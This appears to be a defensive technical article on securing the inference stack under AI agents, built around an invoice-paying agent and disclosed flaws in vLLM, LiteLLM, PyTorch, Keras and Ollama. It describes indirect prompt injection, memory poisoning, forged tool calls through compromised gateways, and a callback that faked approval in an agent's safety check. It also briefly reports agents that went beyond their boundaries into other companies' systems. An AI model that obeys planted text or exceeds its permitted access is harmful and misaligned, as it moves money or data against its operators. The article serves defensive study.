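# Securing the Inferencing Stack Beneath AI Agents: Dependency Scanning, Integrity Checks and Sandboxed Execution

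## The software beneath an AI agent and the three ways to protect it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its environment by calling tools or communicating with other agents. The language model is only one part of this system. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and has no effect until other software loads them, feeds in text and acts on the text the model produces. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and the inferencing stack is all the software and hardware involved, from the graphics processors (GPUs) up to the program that calls the agent's tools.

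The organisation that runs an agent usually wrote very little of its stack. Programmers build software from packages that other people publish, and the packages a program needs to run are its dependencies. Those packages have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which are installed with them even though nobody at the organisation chose them. A panel convened by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of freely shared code, put the open-source dependencies of a typical AI stack at more than 3,000. That is a round number from a talk, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude. Operators' three main defences against bad code in this software are to scan it for known flaws, check that it is what its publisher made, and confine it.

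### One invoice, followed through the stack

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its bills. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier in its memory, and submits a payment request to the company's payment system. The company runs the model on its own server with open-source software. This morning, an invoice for £4,200 arrives from a cleaning firm.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for confining agents, describes the loop in which an agent works: it receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text in front of the model), picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. The cleaning firm's invoice takes three rounds. The model calls a tool to get the supplier's record, calls another to make the payment, and then reports that the job is done. Each round is a separate request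 that travels down the stack and back up, and this section follows the payment round.

The process starts in the orchestrator, the program that builds prompts, reads the model's output and calls tools for the agent. The orchestrator combines the company's instructions, the text of the invoice, the supplier's record and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt, which the model processes as one run of text.

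The prompt then goes to the gateway, a proxy that routes requests to many models and usually stores the keys for all of them. The company uses an open-source gateway called LiteLLM, which checks the orchestrator's key, sends this routine invoice to the company's own server (harder ones go to a paid provider), and logs the request.

The inference engine runs on that server, where it loads the weights and computes the model's output. The engine here is vLLM, which splits the work among several processes, as its *Architecture Overview* describes. An API server receives the request and cuts the text into tokens, which are short, numbered pieces of text. It passes them to the engine core, which selects the requests to run at each step and manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the engine from recomputing earlier text. The core sends the arithmetic to workers, one for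 each GPU. A server with four GPUs therefore runs six processes for one model, and they constantly exchange messages. The engine may also process the invoice in a batch with other agents' requests. Engines commonly do this to make better use of the hardware, as does the one in the system that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes.

The workers read the weights from files when the engine starts. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up roughly 810 gigabytes, according to vLLM, so sixteen GPUs would each load about 50 gigabytes. Loading involves deserialization, which turns stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects. In some file formats, those bytes can include instructions that the computer runs as it reads them, and some models come with their own Python code.

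The workers produce the answer token by token, the engine turns the tokens back into text, and the text returns through the gateway to the orchestrator. The text contains a request to call the payment tool with an amount and an account number. This request has no effect outside the computers until the orchestrator reads it and calls the tool with the company's credentials, which transfers the money.

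The agent's last step is to write to memory. LangChain, the company behind the orchestration library LangGraph, distinguishes two kinds of storage in its documentation. Checkpoints save the state of one thread of work so that an agent can resume after an interruption, while stores keep information across threads. For the invoice agent, a checkpoint records its progress on the current invoice, and the store holds the cleaning firm's name, bank account and payment history. A memory service, often a database, keeps such records between sessions, so the agent will use whatever it writes there today when it processes next month's invoice.

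### What each component trusts, and which secrets it holds

A component trusts an input when it acts on that input without checking it. In a typical build of the invoice agent's stack, the components trust inputs and hold secrets roughly as follows.

| Component | Inputs it trusts | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Model output, records from memory | Credentials for the mailbox, the payment system and the gateway |
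| Gateway | Its own packages, replies from model servers | Keys for every model provider, logged prompts and answers |
| Inference engine | Model files, cached files, messages between its processes | Prompts in progress, the KV cache, any private weights |
| Memory service | Whatever the orchestrator writes | Supplier records, bank details, past conversations |
| Payment tool | Any well-formed request with a valid credential | Authority over the company's account |

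vLLM's developers are open about the engine's assumptions. The engine treats its cache directories as private, according to vLLM's *Security* guide, and loads their contents without a cryptographic check, even in formats that can run code. Traffic between the machines of a multi-machine deployment has no protection by default, and the PyTorch feature that carries part of it accepts connections from anywhere. An operator can set an API key, but the key covers only some of the server's addresses. One address outside its reach offers the same inference as the protected ones, and another lets the caller replace the model's weights. The developers recommend an isolated network and a proxy that blocks every address the operator doesn't need. The engine's safety depends on walls that someone else has to build.

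The gateway has a different weakness because it gathers so much data in one place. According to LiteLLM's security documentation, the gateway encrypts provider keys and credentials in its database but keeps cached prompts, answers and request logs as plain text. For the invoice agent, the plain text would include suppliers' bank details. Encryption helps protect the credentials if a thief copies the database, but it helps much less if hostile code runs inside the gateway, because the decryption key is stored in the gateway's own environment.

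### Known flaws and how severe they are

A CVE is the public identifier of a known software flaw. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists one that matters for the invoice server, *CVE-2026-27893*. Some model repositories contain code, and vLLM has a setting that lets an operator refuse to run it. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, two of vLLM's files overrode that setting, so a malicious repository could let an attacker run commands of their choice on the operator's machine, which is called remote code execution.

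Severity scores rate such flaws from 0 to 10. In the current versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026), the entry for the same vLLM flaw in a database for open-source packages, lists a score of 8.8. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD scores only a flaw's innate features, not each organisation's circumstances, so a critical flaw in a feature a company never switches on may matter less to it than a medium one next to the payment tool. Scores can also be too high, because when a vendor discloses a flaw without details, NVD's analysts assume the worst and assign 10.0.

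Scores are also becoming scarcer. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer add details to every CVE or routinely issue its own score where the submitter had already supplied one. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its analysts could not keep up.

### Three protections, and a case that each one misses

Dependency scanning checks whether a component has a known flaw. A scanner lists the packages in a system with their versions and compares the list with published advisories. Sometimes the list already exists as a bill of materials (SBOM for software, AI-BOM for an AI system), a machine-readable inventory of components. Pinning each dependency to an exact version, or preferably to the hash of its contents, helps because the operator then knows what is actually running. If the invoice server still ran vLLM 0.17, a scanner with an up-to-date database would flag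 it.

A scanner cannot match a flaw that nobody has reported. On 24 March 2026, two malicious releases of the LiteLLM gateway appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the releases were live for about 40 minutes. GitLab's database advisory, *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), is dated the next day. A company that installed the gateway within those 40 minutes and immediately checked it against that database would have found nothing wrong.

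Integrity checking tests whether a component is what its publisher made. It relies on hash functions, which turn an input of any length into an output of fixed length, called a digest. NIST's glossary requires that an approved hash function make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. Changing a single byte of a weights file changes its digest. After the March incident, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) published digests of the releases the team had audited, so that users could compare their copies.

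A digest alone doesn't show who made a file. If both are on the same server, someone who replaces the file can also replace the digest. To address this, the publisher uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Provenance is a signed record of which source and build process produced a file. An attestation is a signed statement about how something was built or what a machine is running, which another party can check.

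None of this would have stopped CVE-2026-27893. The affected vLLM releases were genuine, and their digests would have matched, because the flaw was already in the code when the project published it.

Sandboxing limits what a component can reach if it turns out to be harmful. One definition in NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes an environment that restricts an untrusted application to an essential set of permissions and usually blocks its access to the file system or the network. An engine in a sandbox without internet access could still run malicious code from a model file, but that code would have trouble sending the company's prompts to an outside server. Calling an environment a sandbox doesn't guarantee these restrictions, though. vLLM's optional demonstration tool for model-written Python runs the code in a container that has no network isolation by default, so the code may be able to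 reach internal services.

Even a strict sandbox has to let the agent do its job. Suppose the cleaning firm's invoice is a forgery with a criminal's account number on it. The agent is allowed to call the payment tool and its request is well formed, so the sandbox lets the payment through. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* lists this as a common gap in agent systems, in which an allowed interface can move data or trigger effects outside the intended controls.

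### Four attackers

The publisher of a malicious model needs only a victim who downloads it. Intruder, a security company, lists a vLLM flaw with a severity score of 9.8 that let code in a model repository run while the server was starting up, before any request arrived, so the attacker needed no access to the server's interface. Signatures are little help against this attacker, who can honestly sign the malicious model as their own work.

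A client, meaning a customer with a valid key or anyone else who can reach the server over the network, attacks by sending requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM service for moving KV cache data between machines that deserialized whatever it received, so an attacker could take control of the server by sending a malicious message. The developers had meant the service for private networks only, but PyTorch by default opened it on every network interface, whatever address the operator had set.

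An attacker who takes over an upstream project can publish malicious code under the project's trusted name. This happened with LiteLLM, where GitLab's advisory traces the malicious releases to an exposed access token. Users had good reason to trust the project and received the malware through their normal installation process.

The misdirected agent differs from the others on this list because it belongs to the company. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who leaves the weights, the system prompt and the hosting alone and plants text where the agent will read it. This is indirect prompt injection, and it works because the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions. A line in the cleaning firm's PDF saying that all suppliers have moved to a new bank might be enough. If the agent stores the claim in its memory, the attack persists after the session ends. MINJA,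 one of the attacks reviewed in the paper, plants records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with an average success rate of 76.8%. Agents can also go beyond their intended boundaries without an outside attacker. NVIDIA's engineers point to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026 of agents that did so, in some cases entering other companies' systems, though these agents ran with reduced safeguards.

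### Kinds of evidence

Standards of proof differ across the stack. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing the AI Agent* that reading source code cannot, in general, prove that a server is open to strangers, and that no fixed pattern can decide whether someone has persuaded a model to ignore its safety training. Design analysis can show that a path to harm exists, but not how often anyone takes it. A disclosed flaw is firmer evidence because it ties a weakness to particular versions of a real product, though attackers never exploit many such flaws. Experiments on running servers measure an effect directly, under conditions the experimenters chose. Surveys count what people have deployed, but miss whatever their methods cannot detect. Incident reports describe real damage, often in the words of the organisation that suffered it. Tests of the protections measure rates of detection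 or escape for the attacks in the test set.

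## How a flaw below an agent reaches what the agent does

The concern about the layers below an agent rests on an argument from the stack's design. Each layer acts on what it receives from the one below, so a flaw in an inference engine can lead to a payment even though only the payment system can move money. A flaw can affect what the agent does by four paths, and different measures block them. An attacker may change the model's output on its way to the orchestrator (control), steal keys that the lower layers hold (credentials), reach one agent's request through another's (shared state), or leave something in memory for the agent to read later (persistence).

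In *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) studied systems that combine several models with databases, tools and other software. They collected CVEs from every level of such systems, from LangChain and Ollama down to PyTorch and GPU drivers, and argued that attackers could chain attacks across the levels. In their opening example, a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the computer repeatedly access the same rows of memory. This flips bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer, and if those rows hold the model's weights, the model may start to give wrong answers. The chain is an illustration, and they note that many large models tolerate flipped bits. Their more lasting point is that one flaw can supply what another attack needs. For example, an attack that requires administrator rights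 becomes more likely if a second flaw gives those rights to any user.

### Control: changing the answer after the model has given it

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's response to an agent into the text that people read and the fields that determine what the agent does, such as a tool's name and arguments. For the cleaning firm's invoice, the text might say that the agent is paying the bill, while the fields contain the payment tool, £4,200 and an account number. The orchestrator acts on the fields, which contain no record of who wrote them.

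Anyone who can run code in the gateway can therefore change only the account number. The orchestrator then makes the payment by submitting the altered call with the company's own credential. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that such a gateway holds the whole exchange in plaintext while it handles a request, and that the agent has no way to check whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. Encryption doesn't prevent this because it protects the connections on each side of the gateway separately, not the data inside it. Code running inside the engine can make the same change before the response reaches the gateway, so bypassing the gateway would not stop it.

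Prompt filters and safety training both act too early to stop this. A filter inspects text on its way into the model, and safety training shapes what the model generates. Here the prompt is clean and the model's output is correct, but the output is altered afterwards. A filter on the orchestrator's side would check the altered call, but the call would look like a normal payment to a normal account.

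Luo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. Rewriting one field achieved the attacker's goal in 81.2% of the banking cases. Delimiter and Sandwich, two defences that rearrange the prompt, left the rate at 79.9% and 81.2%. CaMeL, which separates an agent's privileges, lowered it only to 75.8%, and the agent completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks. Prompt injection succeeded much less often than rewriting in the same tests, but Luo and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable, because an injection succeeds only if the model follows it, and rewriting skips that stage.

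The proposed remedy is for the model's provider to sign the fields that the agent acts on, so that a small program beside the agent can check the signature before the agent acts. In the banking tests, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. If a paid provider adopted it, signing would protect the invoices that the company sends to that provider, but it would not stop a compromised engine on the company's own server, because the engine would submit the forged account number for signing.

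### The gateway's admin key

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that let a low-privilege user of the LiteLLM gateway become an administrator and then run code on the gateway. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers then used LiteLLM's callbacks, an extension point that runs on every request, to replace a model's response with a forged tool call to Claude Code, a coding agent. The callback, which did not appear in the administrator's interface, also rewrote the context of the agent's safety check so that the action looked approved.

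Fixing those flaws closes that route to administrator rights, but an administrator can still use callbacks and choose which server answers for each model name, since both are intended features. Someone with the admin key to a fully patched gateway could point the invoice agent's model name at their own server and send back any tool call they liked. No patch can remove this ability because routing requests is the gateway's purpose, so the company should guard the admin key as closely as its payment credential.

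Attackers are already looking for such keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests meant to make gateways send their master key to an outside server. The requests came from many addresses, each active on a single day. These attempts don't show how many gateways sent a key.

### Credentials: using the keys without the agent

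An attacker who gets into the gateway can also steal its keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports two LiteLLM flaws that the security company Check Point published in October 2026. One was a missing permission check that let any account holder change the running configuration and potentially take over the system. The other let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, exposing its keys for AI providers. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9.

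A thief who stole those provider keys could run up the invoice company's bill for model use. To make a payment, the thief would also need the payment credential, which is stored in the orchestrator.

Some ordinary setups put it within reach. The company might run the orchestrator and the gateway on one machine under one account, or let the gateway handle tool connections. The Hacker News notes that when LiteLLM handles those connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the tools' credentials are exposed as well. A credential might also turn up in a log. This apparently happened in October 2026, when an attacker used GitHub tokens from the logs of LiteLLM's own gateway to tamper with a release, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

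The thief uses the payment credential to call the payment system directly. Neither the model nor the agent is involved in the payment, so no check inside the agent can detect it.

### Shared state: one engine, many requests

The engine can safely batch requests from several agents, or reuse cached results between them, only if its code keeps each request's data separate. If the code doesn't, part of another request, such as someone else's account number, could end up in the invoice agent's context or output. As on the control path, the attack leads to a payment when the orchestrator reads the tool call, but here the attacker may need only an ordinary customer's access to the engine.

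Banerjee and colleagues describe the hardware side of this problem. Tenants who share an accelerator also share its caches and working memory, and in earlier experiments researchers recovered details of a neighbour's model by timing its use of those caches and memory. Most of these attacks leak information. It is harder to change a neighbour's output, and harder still to change it to a chosen account number. An accidental mix-up is more likely to produce a malformed request or a payment to the wrong supplier than a payment to a thief.

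This matters more when strangers share the server. If the company runs a server only for its own agents, an attacker must first get into one of those agents. A public service mixes requests from strangers, any of whom could be an attacker.

### Persistence: the output that comes back

An operator can list an ordinary program's dependencies before it runs, but an agent picks up more as it works, including web pages, retrieved records and tools. Yang and colleagues call these dependencies the runtime supply chain and divide them into data that shapes the agent's reasoning and tools that determine what it can do. They also argue that an agent's outputs can return as its inputs, whereas software dependencies run only from supplier to user.

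Suppose that malicious code in the engine changes the model's output while the agent is updating the cleaning firm's record, so the agent saves the wrong bank account. The company discovers the flaw that evening and patches the engine, but the patch doesn't repair records that were already corrupted. When a genuine invoice arrives the next month, the agent looks up the supplier, and the model, though now working correctly, generates a request to pay the wrong account.

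Yang and colleagues' evidence is only partial, because their attacker plants text without compromising the engine. In one study they review, poisoning 0.1% of a document collection was enough for a 70% success rate on targeted questions. In another, a malicious prompt spread from one email assistant to the next through tools the assistants had permission to use. These results show that bad records can steer agents. They don't show that a compromised engine could write such a record, but that follows from the control path.

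An attack can also move down the stack, from what an agent reads to the software beneath it. In the paper's running example, a travel agent reads a blog post that recommends a Python library, then downloads and runs the library. Package managers can execute code during installation, so text the agent read has changed the software beneath it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that one malicious entry in a shared registry of agent skills can reach every agent that automatically installs from it. The invoice agent does not need to install anything, so the company should not let it.

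### What stops the payment

All four paths end at the payment system, which makes it the best place for a check. The system can keep its own list of suppliers and their account numbers, which only finance staff can change, through a separate login. A payment to a thief's account then fails whether the account number came from the gateway, a mixed-up batch or an old memory record. A thief with the payment credential can pay only the company's existing suppliers.

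A payment of the wrong amount to a genuine supplier would still get through, so the amount needs its own check against a contract or purchase order that the agent cannot edit. If the contract price is £4,200, a request for £42,000 fails. A dishonest supplier who is already on the list and stays within the contract would pass both checks.

These checks work only if they don't depend on the compromised component. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, put a malicious router between four coding agents and their models. For each condition, they injected 400 harmful tool calls into each of three programming tasks. The agents' built-in permission settings blocked none of these calls, even in the modes that restricted or reviewed actions. Claude Code's read-only planning mode failed because it enforced the restriction through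 the prompt, and the automated reviews failed because their requests passed through the same router.

Checks outside the router did better. A list of approved web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the injected calls, depending on how subtly the router had disguised them. A separate model that reviewed each call over a direct connection stopped 39% to 64%, though in some configurations more than half of the actions it blocked were harmless. Code is hard for any such check because a harmful command can be written in countless ways. A payment has a payee and an amount, so an exact rule can cover much more of the danger, though the study did not test such rules.

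Fu and colleagues also left out the mode in which Claude Code asks a person for approval, so their zeros do not apply to human review. Luo and colleagues give reason for caution about human review, because in their coding experiments the altered programs passed their public tests and the change logs and transcripts looked clean. A manager who approves the cleaning firm's payment from the agent's summary relies on text that may have come from the attacker, so the payment system should show the manager the payee and amount it has received.

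Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If the orchestrator's credential covers one payment and expires after ten minutes, an attacker who finds a copy in last week's log can't use it. These limits give less protection while hostile code is running in the orchestrator, because that code can use each new credential as it arrives.

Each customer, or at least any agent that can spend money, should have a separate engine process and cache so that tenants don't share state. This uses the hardware less efficiently, because the engine can no longer batch those requests together.

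To address persistence, Yang and colleagues propose labelling outside text as untrusted, tracking the label through the model's reasoning, and blocking sensitive actions that depend on that text until a person or a cleaning step clears them. This works well against a forged PDF but less well against a compromised engine, because the bad account number would then come from a component the system treats as trusted. Keeping bank details out of the agent's writable memory is simpler and covers both cases.

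### What spreads by necessity, and how often

With these conditions in view, the argument from design divides as follows.

| Path | What follows from the design | What depends on configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Code in the engine or gateway can change the tool calls it handles | Whether the payment system accepts the changed call |
| Credentials | Code in a process can use the keys that process holds | Whether those keys can move money, and for how long |
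| Shared state | A failure to separate requests can affect everyone on the same engine | Who shares the engine and its cache |
| Persistence | A false record outlives the flaw that produced it | Whether the agent can write bank details and the payment relies on them |

An attacker who exploits a flaw to run code in the engine or gateway can therefore always change the agent's instructions. If providers signed their outputs, this would no longer be true of the gateway, but it would still be true of the engine. Whether the attacker can then reach the company's money depends on configuration. Many flaws don't let an attacker change the instructions at all. For example, a flaw that can only crash the engine would only delay the cleaning firm's payment.

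Design analysis cannot show how often any of this happens. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measured rate. It tested 28 paid routers bought from online storefronts and 400 free ones collected from public communities. Nine of the 428, about 2%, injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account. These were cheap services run by strangers, so the invoice company can infer little from the 2% about a gateway it runs itself.

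The count may also be too low for the routers that Liu and colleagues did test. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) reports that one router behaved normally for 50 requests before it began altering commands, and another targeted sessions in which the agent acted without human approval. A short test could miss both. There is no comparable count of attacks on payment agents that run on companies' own servers, or of payment systems that would accept an account number confirmed only by the agent.

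## Disclosed flaws in model files and the code that loads them

An attacker can try to run code in the invoice company's engine by publishing a model. Suppose the company downloads a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to read scanned bills better. The engine opens the model's files before the agent sends its first request, and it does this on the server that will later process every supplier's bank details. Since early 2025, researchers have disclosed flaws in how PyTorch, Keras, vLLM and Ollama open model files.

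### Pickle files run as programs

Python programs often save data with pickle, a module in Python's standard library. Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes these instructions as a simple program, which Python runs when it loads the file.

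Most of the instructions do harmless work, such as storing a number or adding an item to a list. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* describes two riskier ones, GLOBAL, which fetches a function or class by name, and REDUCE, which calls it. They exist because a saved model may contain objects that only their own code can rebuild. By default, pickle doesn't check what the named function does, so it can call one that runs a command on the server just as it calls one that rebuilds a tensor, the grid of numbers that holds a model's weights. The command then runs with all the engine's permissions.

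Python carries out the instructions one at a time as it reads them. A harmful instruction near the start therefore takes effect even if the rest of the file is corrupt, as a researcher explains in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. A malicious file can also build a working set of weights. The model would then read invoices well while an intruder had access to the company's server, and no test of the model's answers would reveal the intruder.

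Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file imports, and scanners such as Picklescan look for dangerous ones but miss some malicious files. The security company Trail of Bits concludes in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models from public sites have little or no protection against malicious files.

### What safetensors removes and other formats keep

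Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. According to the format's documentation on Docs.rs, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, the header follows as structured text, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. For each tensor, the header lists a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.

The documentation's example is a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. It holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so its data must take up exactly 8,192 bytes. A loader can calculate this size before it reads the data, and reject the file if the tensor's start and end positions don't match it. The file contains no instructions to execute, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. It adds that a 100-megabyte limit on the header stops malformed files from exhausting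 memory.

To run a model, an engine needs the weights and information about how the layers connect, how to split text into tokens, and how to format a conversation. Publishers who use safetensors usually put this information in separate files, such as config.json. GGUF, the format that Ollama uses, stores it in the same file as the weights. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as an archive with its own config.json, which lists the layers to rebuild.

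| Format | How a program loads it | What it carries besides weights | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (PyTorch's .pt and .pth files) | Runs the instructions in the file | Almost any Python object, and calls to functions | Commands run on the server |
| Safetensors | Reads a header, then the numbers | Optional free-form text | Other code acts on that text or on files beside the weights |
| GGUF | Reads metadata, then the numbers | Model settings, tokenizer data, usually a chat template | False sizes or an altered template |
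| Keras (.keras) | Rebuilds the layers in a configuration file | Layers, some with custom functions | The configuration names a harmful function |

### Safe files and unsafe libraries

Safetensors files can hold free-form text. Docs.rs' *safetensors 0.2.8*, the documentation of an early version, already allowed it for notes about the model. In January 2026, Unit 42 reported that FlexTok, a library by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, could run code hidden in that text. PyTorch's statement about the format still holds, because reading the file runs no code. The danger came from what FlexTok did with the text afterwards.

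FlexTok passed the text to Hydra, a tool that creates the objects named in a configuration. FlexTok's developers expected the configuration to name the library's own classes, but Hydra accepts the name of any function, along with arguments. Unit 42 found the same mistake in NVIDIA's NeMo and Salesforce's Uni2TS. Uni2TS, like FlexTok, works only with safetensors. The NeMo flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format.

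More libraries may be vulnerable. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. A library can use Hydra safely if it checks the names first, so these are not necessarily all vulnerable.

Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 easily evaded it by reaching the same functions under other names. NVIDIA's repair was better. It listed what NeMo may load and made NeMo check the object behind each name as well as the name itself. The object check matters because NeMo imports parts of Python's operating-system module, so a name that begins with "nemo" can still lead to a function that runs system commands.

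### Restricted loading in PyTorch and Keras

PyTorch still has to open the many pickle files already in circulation. Its main protection is the weights_only setting, which lets a file call only functions on an approved list. In April 2025, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reported that a malicious file could run commands even when loaded with this setting, which PyTorch's documentation had described as safe. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, and the developers fixed it in 2.6.0.

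Ji'an Zhou, who found that flaw, also found a second one, which PyTorch's developers fixed in version 2.10.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the restricted loader didn't check that instructions meant for dictionaries were acting on dictionaries, or that the stated number of elements matched the data in the file. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. An approved list of functions doesn't prevent this attack, because the file doesn't need to call a forbidden function.

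The setting is still worth using because, on a current version, it blocks the ordinary pickle attack, in which a file names a harmful function. Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298 Getting Remote Code Execution in NVIDIA Merlin*, which describes a pickle flaw in another NVIDIA library, recommends weights_only for every PyTorch load but also tells developers not to rely on a single measure.

Keras has a similar setting, safe mode, which rejects Python code embedded in a model. But an attacker doesn't need to embed code if the configuration can name a function already on the machine. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) describes a flaw that let an altered config.json run any Python function, with arguments chosen by the attacker, even with safe mode on. Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*, a copy of the Keras advisory, lists Keras 3.9 as the first fixed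 version.

The fix allowed only functions from Keras and its companion packages, but one of those functions downloads files. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) reported that a researcher at the security company JFrog had used it to write a file of his choice to the victim's machine, which in many cases is enough to take over the machine. Operators who had upgraded to 3.9 to fix the first flaw had to upgrade again to 3.11.

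Keras also silently ignored safe mode when it opened files in the older .h5 format, according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) described a type of layer that loads a second model from elsewhere without applying safe mode to it. The second model's code runs when the first model produces an answer, so a company that monitored the server only while the first model loaded could miss it.

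### vLLM's setting for refusing a model's code

Some new models need layers that the inference engine's developers haven't written yet, so the models' publishers include Python code in the repository. The auto_map entry in config.json gives the code's location. In vLLM, the trust_remote_code setting controls whether the engine may run that code. Between December 2025 and March 2026, researchers disclosed three ways vLLM ran it even though the operator had set trust_remote_code to false.

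The first flaw was in the code that reads the configuration of one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The code followed the auto_map entry and ran whatever it found, without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448* notes that the entry could point to a different repository. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless-looking model whose configuration pointed to malicious code elsewhere, and someone who inspected only the model's own repository would find no code. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw. The advisory text calls it critical, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) scores it 7.1, which is high.

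Another part of vLLM had the same flaw more broadly. While identifying the model type at startup, the engine loaded auto_map code without checking the setting, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026). The code could be in a local folder, so cutting the server off from the internet would not have helped if the company had already downloaded the malicious repository. The developers fixed this in version 0.14.0.

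The third case is CVE-2026-27893, the override introduced in the first section. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) traces it to two files, one for a Nemotron vision model and one for Kimi K2.5. Both files passed a hardcoded "true" to Hugging Face's software instead of the operator's setting. The two earlier fixes worked, but these calls didn't go through them. An operator who promptly installed both fixes, in 0.11.1 and 0.14.0, still didn't have a fully working setting until 0.18.0.

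Another record, CVE-2026-4944, almost certainly describes the same flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) names the same two files and the same hard-coded value, and describes the flaw as a gap left by the two earlier fixes. The bug-bounty platform huntr reserved the number on 26 March 2026, the day NVD received the first record. Because the duplicate lists every version up to the latest as affected and gives no fixed version, a company that installed the repair in March could still get a scanner warning in June.

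In June 2026, NVD published a related flaw, CVE-2026-41523, in vLLM's code for loading activation functions, the simple mathematical functions applied between a model's layers. vLLM's developers had written a security check there as an assert, a Python statement meant for catching programming mistakes. Python skips all assert statements in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code on the server, according to NVD. Servers running Python in its normal mode were not exposed. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw, which NVD doesn't connect to trust_remote_code.

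The three failures of trust_remote_code happened because several parts of vLLM could load code from a repository, and each needed its own check. It would be safer to let only one function load outside code, and have that function stop with an error when the operator has refused such code. A developer adding support for a new model then couldn't skip the check by accident. OSV's advisory describes a narrower remedy, which passes the operator's setting to the two faulty calls and adds a clear error message. This fixes those calls, but developers could still make the same mistake elsewhere.

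A single point of enforcement can still have flaws. PyTorch already had one restricted loader for weights_only, and Zhou broke it twice. But when enforcement is in one place, each fix covers every model.

### Ollama and the tensor that was too short

Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer or server. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, that leaks data without running any of the attacker's code. The flaw is in quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

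A user can upload a GGUF file and ask Ollama to quantize it. The file gives the shape of each tensor, and Ollama used that shape without checking it against the amount of data in the file. If a file contained 8,192 bytes for a tensor but gave its size as a million two-byte numbers, Ollama would read past the tensor's data into almost two megabytes of unrelated server memory. It then wrote what it had read into the new model file, which the attacker could send to their own server using Ollama's ordinary feature for publishing models.

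The leaked memory could include other users' prompts, system prompts, and keys stored in the server's environment. If the invoice company ran its model on Ollama, an attacker might obtain the cleaning firm's bank details from a recent prompt. The Hacker News reports that the language Ollama is written in normally prevents a program from reading past the end of its data, but that the developers had used a package that bypasses this protection.

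Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw by comparing the number of elements with the actual size of the data before quantization begins. The attacker supplies the model file, so downloading models only from reputable publishers would not have prevented the attack. The attacker needs only network access to Ollama, which doesn't require a login by default. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers open to the internet.

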